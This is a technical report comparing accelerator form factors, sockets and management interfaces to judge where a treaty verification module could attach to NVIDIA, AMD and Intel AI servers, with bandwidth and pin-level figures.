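# Where could one verification module attach to different AI servers? Accelerator form factors and management interfaces compared

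## What is an external verification module, and what does it need from a server?

An external verification module is a separately made device that attaches to an AI server, or to the server's cabling, and gathers evidence of what the AI chips inside have been computing. The idea comes from research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, and only early prototypes exist. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for AI computation. They include NVIDIA's and AMD's GPUs, Huawei's Ascend NPUs and a handful of others. Many verification proposals start with accelerators because developers train the largest models on thousands of them at once, and only a few firms can make them. A treaty might cap the computation that goes into any one model, or forbid training above some size without joint approval. Either rule would be of little use unless each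 side could find out what the other side's accelerators did.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China could each verify the other's compliance, and they assume that a cheater would have the resources of a state. The cheater would control the building and the technicians, and would have plenty of time to take a server apart. The two countries' servers also differ. An American data centre is probably full of NVIDIA machines, while a Chinese one may use accelerators from Huawei, NVIDIA, or both.

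Ideally, a neutral inspector would look at everything and report only whether the rules were followed. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that the major powers could find or create an inspector they would all trust with that much access, and propose using hardware instead. The chip makers' own hardware is a poor candidate because Beijing has little reason to believe a report from NVIDIA's firmware, or Washington one from Huawei's. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) add that commercial security features face weaker attackers than a treaty would, are rushed to market, and are often closely integrated with the rest of the maker's proprietary system. Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make new hardware unnecessary, since they can establish a claim about a computation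 without revealing the computation, but they still require far too much computation for AI workloads, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP. The remaining option is a device that neither chip maker controls.

### The flexHEG proposal

One of the most detailed designs for such a device is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* required that any technically viable way of bypassing the check, including sophisticated physical tampering, permanently disable the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) loosened this into a range of options, some of them weaker and much quicker to build. This later version is the one that matters for servers already in place.

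The module has two main components, a Guarantee Processor and a Secure Enclosure. The Guarantee Processor collects data about the accelerator's activity, checks the data against an agreed rule and, if the accelerator followed the rule, signs a certificate with a secret key. The owner can show the certificate to whoever wants proof. The data stay inside the device, so the other country learns that a training run stayed under the cap but learns nothing about the model itself.

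This processor can be far less powerful than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to double-check the work of one of the accelerator's compute units, which by their count takes about 1/192 of the power of an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. A small processor is an advantage because outsiders have to audit it. They could publish the whole design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen samples, which no accelerator maker would welcome for its main product. The processor also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back, a source of random numbers, protected storage for its keys, and a way to accept updates only when the agreed parties have approved them.

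A Secure Enclosure guards all this against physical interference. In a tamper-evident enclosure, interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure also has sensors, such as a conductive mesh in its walls, that detect a breach and trigger the deletion of secret keys, or even the destruction of the accelerator by a surge from charged capacitors. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, where the aim is to ensure that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Tamper response is required only for a promise about future use, which the owner must be unable to break even openly. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also settles on tamper evidence, by analogy with nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible.

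Even that lower standard is not easy to meet, because old tamper-evident seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated. Petrie and Aarne answer that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be difficult to hide from the cameras that most data centres already have. Their argument seems right for a violation that needs thousands of chips, but much weaker for one that needs a few dozen.

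The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of chips, a rack or an entire building. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit a particular accelerator, but they make maintenance harder. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which Petrie and Aarne cite, used about 16,000 accelerators and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, so technicians would want to open the enclosure often. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. The firm TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to its own recruitment notice, which jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong.

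Even if neither chip maker controls the module, whoever builds it will be subject to some government. Aarne and Petrie consider a joint design in which each side must justify every choice to the other. Failing that, each bloc could supply its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two outputs disagreed. The blocs might also build the enclosures for each other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make them well. Aarne and Petrie worry more about the physical defences than about the logic, because engineers can formally prove that a circuit is correct but have no equivalent proof for physical defences. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about trusting any single component, because a factory could make malicious changes deep inside a chip that nobody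 could patch afterwards. Their design puts a device on the data centre's external cables and does not need a processor that both sides trust.

### Built in or added later

An integrated flexHEG would sit on the accelerator's own silicon or circuit board. Signals that never leave a chip are much harder to intercept or forge, so this arrangement is the most secure. It also offers the best access to data. But it requires the accelerator maker's active help, takes years, and doesn't cover accelerators already in service.

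A retrofitted flexHEG is an external module in the strict sense, because it is manufactured separately and added to a finished server. An attacker may therefore find it easier to separate from the accelerator, and it also needs guarding on its way from the factory to the data centre. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster than making new hardware, but modern accelerators accept only firmware signed by their maker, so this approach would need the chip maker's cooperation.

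Three of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals define the attachment problem: "Standard rack/interconnect compatibility", "Compatibility with different types of accelerators" and "Short notice integration". The last is for cases where countries had no chance to cooperate years before a treaty. Other goals limit the burden on the owner. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping added cost within 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% where governments strongly support the scheme.

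These goals conflict. A module that connects more deeply to an accelerator gathers better evidence, but less of its design can be reused with another maker's product. A module that fits every product may end up attached where it can observe very little. Whether any attachment point avoids this trade-off depends on how servers are built.

### Inside an eight-accelerator server

A common kind of AI server holds eight accelerators. Each is a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The HBM holds working data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The package sits on an accelerator module, a small board with connectors underneath and a heat sink or liquid-cooled plate on top. The eight modules plug into a baseboard, a large board that carries the wiring between them. A part's form factor is its agreed size, mounting and connectors,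 and manufacturers use different ones.

One or two ordinary processors, called the host, run the operating system and assign work to the accelerators. Programs, input data and results travel between the host and the accelerators over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. The accelerators exchange intermediate results with each other over scale-up links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which are much faster than PCIe. Network interface controllers (NICs) connect the server to the outside. The accelerators use them to exchange data with other servers over the scale-out network, while a separate front-end network usually handles storage and internet traffic.

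Two other parts, the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the power supplies, carry no AI data. The BMC is a small computer, independent of the host, that monitors temperatures, fans and power and can restart the machine. It communicates over management buses, which are low-speed connections that carry sensor readings and commands. The power supplies power the whole server, and the current they deliver rises and falls with its workload.

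These paths differ widely in speed. For NVIDIA's H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the processor and its HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. A recent NIC, NVIDIA's ConnectX-8, handles up to 100 gigabytes per second. Management buses are several orders of magnitude slower than any of these. On an H100, a module on PCIe that only copied memory could capture at most one byte in 23 of what the processor exchanges with its HBM. It could take samples or occasional snapshots, but could not record all of this traffic continuously.

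Encryption also takes more computing power the closer a module sits to the processor, so a module there would have to be more like a high-performance chip itself. To guarantee that data reach only approved accelerators, a module must encrypt everything that passes through it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing power equal to about 11% of an H100 for all HBM traffic, 3% for all NVLink traffic and 0.5% for PCIe.

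NVIDIA's NVL72 spreads 72 accelerators over the trays of one rack, four to a tray. Its fastest links, the NVLink connections, run out of each tray and through the rack to separate switch trays, so somebody could in principle reach them, whereas an eight-accelerator server keeps those links inside the box.

### What a module could measure

Petrie and Aarne name five kinds of data that could support a claim about an accelerator's use. Each is available through particular paths and has a characteristic weakness.

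| Data | What it can show | Path that gives access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Model weights, training state, architecture | Direct reads of HBM over PCIe, from an added card or a NIC | Other components on the route could falsify the reads |
| Instructions | Which programs the accelerator received | PCIe, between host and accelerator | Proves little unless the accelerator really executes what it receives |
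| Network traffic | How accelerators divide a job among themselves | NICs and network cables; scale-up links for traffic inside a server | A module at the NIC misses the scale-up links |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory accesses, link use | The accelerator's firmware, over PCIe or possibly a management bus | The maker's firmware produces the figures |
| Power | When the accelerator works, and how hard | Power leads, or sensor readings through the BMC | Many kinds of computing look alike |

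Memory is the richest of these. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne take from earlier work by Shavit, the device takes snapshots of memory at random moments and stores a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and nobody can feasibly produce different data with the same one. At audit time the developer hands over the full snapshots, which must match the stored hashes, along with the code and training data that explain how the model got from each snapshot to the next. A developer who trained something else in the meantime would need to invent a false history that matches the hashes already stored.

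The drawback is that auditors see the developer's secrets. A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes a system meant to avoid this by sending the verifier only signed hashes. The developer keeps the data and, when challenged, feeds a random part of it into a secure facility that releases only an agreed finding. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a similar division of labour, with narrow-purpose hardware in the data centres and a mutually verified data centre to do the analysis. A module that only has to record and hash data can be much simpler than one that judges compliance on the spot, though it still needs access to the data.

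A module might read the H100's built-in performance counters, which, as Ansari notes, already track floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of AI training), instructions, memory accesses, and NVLink and PCIe traffic. But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging and exposes them through firmware interfaces. They may be adequate for verifying a cooperative cloud company's activity. Between rival states, however, the module would depend on data from the chip's own firmware, which it is largely meant to avoid.

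Power readings, by contrast, are hard to fake without physical changes to the machine, but they are ambiguous. One flexHEG prototype already relies on high-resolution power measurements. Ansari points out that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate. Classifiers that combine power with network and processor readings have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but on machines whose users were not trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power and similar outside measurements to be difficult against a state, though more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code and can record what an honest workload looks like.

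Several sources together are better than any one, since a cheat has to falsify all of them consistently. Petrie and Aarne use the term "Interlock" for a component that sits directly on the main data path, so that data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through it. A module outside that path depends on what other components send it. An Interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, which is useful when the accelerator's maker will not share its designs. For an Interlock that third parties could add, they favour the NIC, even though this leaves the scale-up links uncovered.

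### Five tests for an attachment point

An attachment point is any place in or around a server where someone could connect a verification module. Whether it is usable depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the module fit mechanically? There must be room for it, a connector of the right shape, and a way for its heat to escape without spoiling the cooling of everything else.
2. Are power and signals compatible? The pins have to supply a voltage the module can run on, and carry signals of a kind and speed it can handle.
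3. Does the module use the device's protocol? Both ends need the same message formats and commands, and the firmware at the far end has to grant what the module requests.
4. Does enough evidence reach it? That depends on the rule. A limit on how many accelerators may work together calls mainly for network data, while a limit on total training computation calls for much more.
5. Could the operator bypass it unnoticed? The operator might unplug the module, route work around it, or leave it in place and feed it false data.

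A verification module built as a PCIe card can fit a server's slot, draw power from it and be listed by the host as a working device, yet still be unable to read an accelerator's memory. PCIe specifies how data moves between devices, but each maker decides which data other devices can read from its accelerators. NVIDIA supports direct reads of its accelerators' HBM by other companies' devices, through its own interface. However, in the version that Petrie and Aarne describe, those reads are blocked when the owner switches on confidential computing, NVIDIA's feature for shielding a workload from the rest of the machine. The same card may also fit and power up in a server with AMD's or Huawei's accelerators, but it can't read their memory using software written for NVIDIA's interface.

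A module can also have the right electrical interface but be the wrong size. Server makers have a standard, the DC-SCM, for a replaceable card that carries the BMC and security chips. Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA's version for the NVL72 keeps the standard's electrical interface but is 10% smaller, so a module built to the published dimensions would be too large. This problem is easier to fix than the blocked memory reads, because the board can be redesigned without NVIDIA's permission, while unblocking the reads requires a change that probably only NVIDIA can make.

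Even if NVIDIA allowed the PCIe card to read any data, that data might not be trustworthy. Reads over PCIe pass through several other components, all of which the operator controls, and Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated attacker might be able to forge the replies. The card could then collect a complete and orderly record of a training run that never took place.

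## Could it attach at NVIDIA's accelerator socket?

In an eight-accelerator NVIDIA server, everything that enters or leaves an accelerator module goes through its socket on the baseboard. Unlike the PCIe card, a verification module there would not depend on other components to relay data to it. It would be an interposer, a thin board with a plug underneath and a copy of the socket on top. The accelerator module would sit on the interposer instead of directly on the baseboard.

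### What goes through the socket

NVIDIA calls its form factor for these modules SXM, and has changed it between generations of chips. A public pin map exists for an old version, SXM2. bbenchoff (2025), in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, found that an SXM2 module has two connectors. The first has 400 contacts, of which 130 supply 12-volt power and 64 carry a sixteen-lane PCIe link. Most of the others are electrical ground. The second is for NVLink.

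The H100 uses a later version, SXM5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured*, NVIDIA changed the connector layout, probably in part because the module's power had risen to 700 watts. An interposer built for the older socket would therefore not fit the newer one. The SXM5 module also carries its own voltage regulators, which convert the incoming supply to the much lower voltage the chip needs.

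NVIDIA sells the modules already mounted on a baseboard called HGX, and server makers build a chassis around it. NVIDIA's *HGX Form Factor Specification* (Norton and Ober, 2022) describes the H100 version. It holds eight modules and four NVSwitch chips, which pass NVLink traffic between the modules. With its heat sinks, it measures 553 by 416 by 153 millimetres and weighs about 32 kilograms. Its external connectors are all along one edge and carry power, a sixteen-lane PCIe link for each accelerator, and some slow management signals.

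The main reason to consider the socket is access to NVLink traffic between the accelerators, which never leaves the board and passes through no other detachable connection. A device at the board's edge could reach the socket's PCIe lanes without using the socket, through connectors that NVIDIA has documented.

### What NVIDIA publishes

The specifications for building a server around an HGX board are public. Norton and Ober specify the edge connectors, mounting screws and acceptable voltages, and they hoped that rival chip makers would design boards for the same chassis. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body, planned to base its next baseboard on the HGX dimensions, according to its *NVIDIA contributes H100 Tensor Core based HGX baseboard physical spec to OCP*.

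The specification doesn't describe the pins of the SXM socket. A server maker doesn't need them, since the modules arrive already installed. For further detail, Norton and Ober refer readers to an NVIDIA design guide and to documents on NVOnline, NVIDIA's portal for partners. Server makers' manuals don't describe the pins either. For example, Lenovo's *SXM5 PCIe switch board connectors* shows where each connector is, including one for GPU management, but not what the individual pins do. By contrast, the pins for OAM, the form factor that AMD and Intel use, are published in the Open Compute Project's *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification*.

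In mid-2025, NVIDIA still kept the SXM2 pin assignment and mechanical drawings under non-disclosure agreements, even though the product was years past its peak. bbenchoff worked out the power and PCIe pins anyway, using a multimeter, digital calipers and a third-party carrier card from China. A government laboratory could presumably work out the same pins for SXM5.

But that carrier card held a single module, so its maker had left off the NVLink connector, and the exercise produced no map of the NVLink pins. The exercise also left 31 pins on the first connector unidentified and revealed no management connection. Someone with a complete baseboard could trace the NVLink pins to the NVSwitch chips, but they couldn't use a multimeter to learn how the two ends start a link, correct errors or format data.

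The US government could perhaps compel NVIDIA to supply the documents. The Chinese government would also need to see them to check that the interposer covered every lane.

### The rack-scale systems have no SXM socket

An SXM interposer also would not fit much of NVIDIA's recent hardware. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis study (Chu, Patel and Nishball 2026), reports that most of the company's Blackwell accelerators are in rack-scale systems. In the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, the accelerators share a board called Bianca with the host processor. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has a larger equivalent called Strata, which carries two Rubin accelerators and one Vera processor. NVIDIA also describes this combination as a single motherboard in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. The SemiAnalysis study mentions sockets for the processor's memory but none for the accelerators. These boards have no separate accelerator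 module to lift, so there is nowhere to put an SXM-style interposer.

These racks are now common. NVIDIA began shipping Vera Rubin racks for revenue in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. By December it was shipping more than 1,000 a month, equivalent to 72,000 accelerators, according to 박's report from an NVIDIA conference, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026). NVIDIA is also continuing its eight-accelerator line with the HGX Rubin NVL8, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026). An interposer might therefore still be relevant to part of the new generation if NVIDIA keeps a detachable module in that system.

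The Strata board does have detachable connections. Connectors on its underside take PCIe signals to a midplane, an upright circuit board across the middle of the tray. Others at the back lead to the NVLink switches, and separate connectors at the sides bring in power. A designer could try an interposer at one of these connections, but each carries only part of what passes through an SXM socket. Covering all of them would take several devices, and every one would have to fit into a tray whose parts slide together with very little clearance.

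NVIDIA is unlikely to let others use that room. NVIDIA (2026) calls the underlying rack design open source, and NVIDIA (2024) gave the OCP the GB200 rack's architecture, tray mechanicals, cooling specifications and the space that its NVLink cables occupy. This material mostly describes how the parts fit together. Chu and colleagues report that customers may substitute their own versions of only three parts of the Vera Rubin tray: the front-end network module, the power delivery module and the management modules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* relays a market rumour that NVIDIA would ship the trays fully assembled.

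The generation after that looks no better for an interposer. heise online's *Kyber Rack* describes Rubin Ultra systems with processors and accelerators on one board, connected through a midplane. Lockwood examined the hardware on display and noted that a copper midplane replaces the current NVLink cables.

### Fitting a board under the module

In the servers that do have SXM sockets, an interposer would raise the accelerator module by the thickness of a circuit board plus a second pair of mated connectors, probably several millimetres. It would not come between the chip and its heat sink, so it need not make heat transfer worse. But in an air-cooled server, the raised heat sinks might hit the lid or disturb the airflow. In a liquid-cooled one, the cold plates and their pipes would all have to move up together.

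Recent servers have much less spare height than the H100 generation. Supermicro's *Liquid-Cooled 2-OU B300 System* holds eight Blackwell accelerators in a chassis about 96 millimetres high, much shorter than an H100 baseboard with its heat sinks on. On Vera Rubin, a single cold plate covers the whole Strata board, including both accelerators, the processor and its memory, so raising one chip would require redesigning the plate. The interposer's electronics would also need cooling, and they would sit under an accelerator that gives off 700 watts.

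Supplying power through the interposer is easier. Norton and Ober specify 48 to 54 volts for the baseboard. If the modules receive that voltage unchanged, as seems likely, the current is

700 watts ÷ 54 volts ≈ 13 amps.

A board with many power contacts can carry 13 amps without much difficulty. At SXM2's 12 volts, the same power would require 58 amps, and the interposer's copper would give off about 20 times as much heat, because heat in a conductor rises with the square of the current.

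The result depends on the interposer being on the supply side of the voltage regulators. On a Strata board, the regulators are on the board and deliver about 1 volt to the chip. Retrofitting an interposer directly under a 2,300-watt Rubin package seems hopeless, because it would have to carry roughly 2,300 amps while leaving thousands of tiny connections intact.

Signal loss is harder to judge. Chu and colleagues explain why fast signals fade on a circuit board. At high frequencies, the current crowds towards the surface of the copper, where any roughness adds resistance. The insulating material absorbs some of the energy, and abrupt changes in the path, such as a plated hole between layers, reflect part of the signal. An interposer adds a connector and more plated holes to every lane, including lanes it doesn't read.

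PCIe might well survive an interposer. On the H100 baseboard, each accelerator's PCIe link already has a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal and sends out a fresh copy, and the remaining distance to the module is short. NVLink is more doubtful. In the GB200 tray, NVIDIA used cables for network signals of 200 gigabits per second because a circuit board would have lost too much of the signal between the back half of the tray and the front. This suggests that NVIDIA has little margin for further signal loss, but it doesn't prove that an interposer would fail, because that distance is far longer than the thickness of an interposer. The HGX specification gives no figure for the margin.

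If the margin is too small, the interposer needs retimers for every NVLink lane. These turn it from passive wiring into an active part of the link, with its own delay, heat and faults. The retimers also have to work with NVIDIA's signalling, which again requires the missing documents.

The newest version, NVLink 6, makes even listening difficult. Each pair of wires carries signals in both directions at once, and the two add together on the copper. The receiver at each end recovers the incoming signal by subtracting the outgoing one. A device in the middle has no copy of either signal, so it would have to separate them by their direction of travel, or else end the link and start a new one on its other side. Chu and colleagues note that even a slight timing error in the subtraction can make the link fail, and that NVLink 6 tolerates much less signal loss than ordinary links.

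### How much data a device would have to handle

NVIDIA gives NVLink's speed as 1,800 gigabytes per second for each Blackwell accelerator, adding both directions together. A byte is eight bits, so

1,800 gigabytes per second × 8 = 14,400 gigabits per second, or 14.4 terabits per second.

Half of this bandwidth travels in each direction, so a device that passes the traffic on must receive 7.2 terabits per second from the accelerator and 7.2 from the baseboard, and send the same amounts out. For eight accelerators, the total is 115.2 terabits per second in and 115.2 out. These figures are half as large for the H100 and twice as large for Rubin.

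| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink per accelerator, both directions (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| The same in terabits per second | 7.2 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| Eight accelerators (terabits per second) | 57.6 | 115.2 | 230.4 |
| Storage for a full copy from one accelerator, per hour at top speed (petabytes) | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

NVIDIA's Spectrum-6, a new chip for the largest data-centre network switches, handles 102.4 terabits per second, counted in the same way. A single device relaying the traffic of eight Blackwell accelerators would need more capacity than that. Eight separate interposers would each need about a seventh of Spectrum-6's capacity and would have to fit under an accelerator module. If the only trusted parts available are small, simple chips that both sides can inspect, they would fall far short of what either design needs.

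Copying the traffic is easier than relaying it, because the device doesn't have to send anything on and can miss some data without slowing the accelerators. If it covers all eight sockets, it can record only what each accelerator sends, since every transmission would otherwise appear twice. NVIDIA's switches can combine data on the way, so what arrives is not always identical to what was sent, but a verifier could recompute the combination. Recording only sent data halves the Blackwell total to 57.6 terabits per second. The device would hash this data as it arrived or keep a random sample, rather than store all of it. A 1% sample of everything one Blackwell accelerator sends and receives is 144 gigabits per second, which an ordinary fast network card can handle.

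Sampling cuts the processing and storage but not the wiring, because the device still needs a connection to each lane that it might sample. Petrie and Aarne's low estimate for the cost of encrypting NVLink traffic also implies that the bottleneck is getting the signals in and out rather than doing the arithmetic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some devices for intercepting data between chips could be retrofitted, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. An interposer that read NVLink would almost certainly need such a redesign.

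### Using only power and management signals

A much simpler interposer could measure the current flowing into the module without reading or changing the data. It would draw a few watts from the power pins for itself and connect all the other pins straight through. Its designers would need to identify the power and ground pins, which are the easiest to find, and could ignore the NVLink protocol. This would give a separate power reading for each accelerator, taken before the chip's firmware could alter it.

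Even this device would lengthen all the high-speed lanes, so it would have the signal-loss problem without getting any data. Measuring power where it enters the baseboard avoids that problem and uses connectors that are already public. But it gives only one total for the eight accelerators and the switches, up to 6,860 watts on the H100 board. That total is probably good enough for a limit on a large training run, which keeps thousands of accelerators busy together. Individual readings would help mainly if a rule allowed only some of the eight accelerators to work.

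The case for taking management signals at the socket is even weaker. These signals leave the H100 baseboard through its edge connectors, where two of the lines run at no more than 400 kilohertz, so each carries at most about 400 kilobits per second. That is about 18 million times less than the accelerator's NVLink connections carry. It is enough for temperatures and error counts, but a device could get those more easily from the server's management controller.

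### The five tests

The NVL72 racks fail the mechanical test because they have no accelerator socket. An interposer could fit in an eight-accelerator server, but only with altered cooling and a new design each time NVIDIA changes the socket. Electrically, it could handle the supply current and probably PCIe, but measurements on a real board are needed to determine whether it could handle NVLink. A power-only device passes the protocol test, but one that reads NVLink would need NVIDIA's help or a long reverse-engineering effort.

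A device that could read everything at the socket would provide very good evidence. It would receive the programs and data arriving over PCIe and the accelerator's exchanges with its neighbours, and it could request memory contents with no other component in between to forge the reply. It could not see the traffic between the processor and its HBM, which stays inside the package. NVIDIA says that Rubin extends confidential computing to the whole rack, and if an operator encrypts the links, the device would record only encrypted data unless it also had the keys.

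An operator could bypass an unprotected interposer with a screwdriver. Four screws hold each H100 module to the baseboard, and technicians have to remove them whenever they return a faulty module. The operator could take out the interposer, put the accelerator back in its socket, and leave the interposer running on a spare module doing innocuous work. To prevent this, the builders would have to seal the accelerator and interposer together in a tamper-evident enclosure, and inspectors would have to be involved in replacing failed modules. Sealing would not stop an operator from evading a device that read only NVLink. bbenchoff's carrier card runs an SXM2 module without an NVLink connector, so an operator willing to accept slower training could send the accelerators' traffic over PCIe and the network instead.

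## Does the open accelerator module used by AMD and Intel provide a common socket?

AMD and Intel mount their accelerators on the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), whose drawings and pin list are public. A single interposer could probably measure the power going into both companies' accelerators. It would need separate electronics to read each company's data, because the OAM specification fixes the position of the data lanes but lets each maker choose what to run over them.

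### From Facebook's draft to version 2.0

Before OAM, accelerator boards differed in shape, cooling and wiring, and some needed a unique socket. Engineers therefore built whole systems around one or a few products, according to Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules*. Ordinary PCIe cards fit many servers, but accelerators also need fast links to each other, and on cards those links require extra cables that can obstruct airflow.

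Whitney Zhao, a Facebook engineer, wrote the first draft of a common module in June 2018. Zhao, Jin and colleagues from Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu wrote the finished version, *OCP Accelerator Module Design Specification v1.0*, in which they thank AMD and Intel for help with the engineering analysis. American and Chinese companies wrote the standard together, which might make it more acceptable to both governments.

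The Open Compute Project (OCP) announced the design in March 2019 and has revised it several times. The figures below for later versions come from the *OCP Accelerator Module (OAM) Design Specification v1.5* and a March 2023 draft of version 2.0, titled *Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI)*.

| | Version 1.0 (2019) | Version 1.5 (2022) | Version 2.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module size (mm) | 102 × 165 | 102 × 165 | 102 × 170 |
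| Distance between its two connectors (mm) | 102 | 102 | 107 |
| Connector, made by Molex | Mirror Mezz | Mirror Mezz Pro | Mirror Mezz Pro |
| Main supply | 12 V or 44–59.5 V | 12 V or 44–59.5 V | 44–59.5 V |
| Highest power | 350 W at 12 V, 700 W at 48 V | 350 W at 12 V, 700 W at 48 V | 1,000 W |

Version 1.5 mainly added support for faster lanes, up to 112 gigabits per second each. Version 2.0 moved the two connectors 5 millimetres further apart, so an interposer for the older socket cannot plug into the newer one. Both sockets are in use. Intel (2025) lists its Gaudi 2 accelerator under OAM 1.1 and Gaudi 3 under OAM 2.0, with a different baseboard for each.

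The two halves of a Mirror Mezz connector are identical, so an interposer could carry the same part on both faces. It would raise the module by at least 5 millimetres and weaken the signal on every lane, as an SXM interposer would. Designers can use the OAM documents to estimate how much signal loss is tolerable. In the Open Compute Project's example, a link between two modules can lose 30 decibels in total. Each module may use 8 of those, which leaves 14 for the baseboard and anything a verifier adds. If a baseboard already uses all 14, a passive interposer won't work with it.

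### The Universal Baseboard

OAMs mount on the Universal Baseboard (UBB), which typically holds eight. A team led by Inspur, Hyve, ZT Systems and Inventec wrote the first UBB specification and wanted the board's wiring to work with any protocol, according to the Open Compute Project's *Inspur set to announce 21 OAM reference system in the upcoming OCP*.

The wiring between modules follows one of several patterns. Each module links directly to all seven others on a fully connected board, but to only some of them in a hybrid cube mesh. In a third pattern, all connections go through switches. The baseboard indicates its pattern by the voltages on five pins, although one permitted code means only that the module must identify the pattern some other way. An interposer designer therefore can't tell from the socket alone where a given lane leads.

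NVIDIA's and AMD's designs have more in common at the edge of the baseboard, because the OCP based its UBB 2.0 specification on NVIDIA's HGX board. AMD lists its MI350X baseboard at 417 by 553 millimetres, within a millimetre of NVIDIA's, and the board for the earlier MI300X has what AMD calls "industry-standard HGX host connectors". A device at this edge could therefore work in either company's servers, perhaps with only small wiring changes, but it would miss the traffic between accelerators.

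### What the pins carry

Each of the two connectors has 688 pins, for a total of 1,376. The table groups the pins by function, using the version 2.0 pin list.

| Group | Pins | Who decides what they carry |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 634 | OCP |
| Power | 116 | OCP, except for the level of one low reference voltage |
| Empty pins that isolate the 48-volt supply | 26 | OCP |
| Host link | 64 | OCP specifies PCIe, but the maker may substitute another protocol |
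| Lanes between modules | 448 | The chip maker |
| Management bus | 5 | OCP for the wiring and message formats, the maker for some of the contents |
| Extra management links between modules | 8 | The chip maker |
| Debugging | 14 | OCP for the wiring, the maker for the commands |
| Test | 15 | The chip maker |
| Clocks | 8 | Mostly OCP |
| Reset, identity and status | 27 | Mostly OCP |
| Reserved for future use | 11 | Nobody yet |

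Ground, power and isolation take 776 pins. Of the remaining 600, about three-quarters belong to the lanes between modules. These lanes form seven links of 16, and each lane has one pair of pins for sending and another for receiving. OCP specified the lanes' positions and electrical limits, but not the protocol. A maker may also use the seventh link as a second connection to the host, or for its own purpose.

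An interposer could therefore draw power from the same pins and connect to the PCIe lanes in the same place under any OAM 2.0 accelerator. But most of the evidence about how accelerators share a job travels over other lanes, whose signals depend on the chip.

### The same lanes in AMD's and Intel's modules

AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 both use the current OAM socket. AMD puts eight MI300X modules on a UBB 2.0 board, and Supermicro's *PCIe Interface* describes the Gaudi 3 module as compliant with OAM 2.0. Both modules connect to the host through sixteen lanes of fifth-generation PCIe.

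On the other 112 lanes they differ. The MI300X uses all of them for AMD's own protocol, Infinity Fabric, with sixteen lanes to each of its seven neighbours. Each lane carries 32 gigabits per second, according to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal*. In one direction, each neighbour link therefore carries

16 × 32 gigabits per second = 512 gigabits per second, or 64 gigabytes per second.

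Gaudi 3 uses only 48 of the lanes but runs them much faster. Kaplan's *Intel Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator* (2024) describes them as 24 Ethernet ports of 200 gigabits per second, which means two lanes per port. Intel's *Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator Cluster Ref Design White Paper* assigns 21 ports to connections inside the server and three to the network outside. An equal split of the 21 ports among the seven neighbouring accelerators gives each one three ports, or six lanes.

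| | AMD MI300X | Intel Gaudi 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Host link | 16 lanes of PCIe | 16 lanes of PCIe |
| Other lanes in use, of 112 | 112 | 48 |
| Signalling rate per lane (gigabits per second) | 32 | 112 |
| Protocol between modules | Infinity Fabric | Ethernet with RoCE |
| Lanes to each neighbour | 16 | 6 |
| Data rate to each neighbour, one direction (gigabytes per second) | 64 | 75 |
| Route to other servers | PCIe | 6 of the Ethernet lanes |

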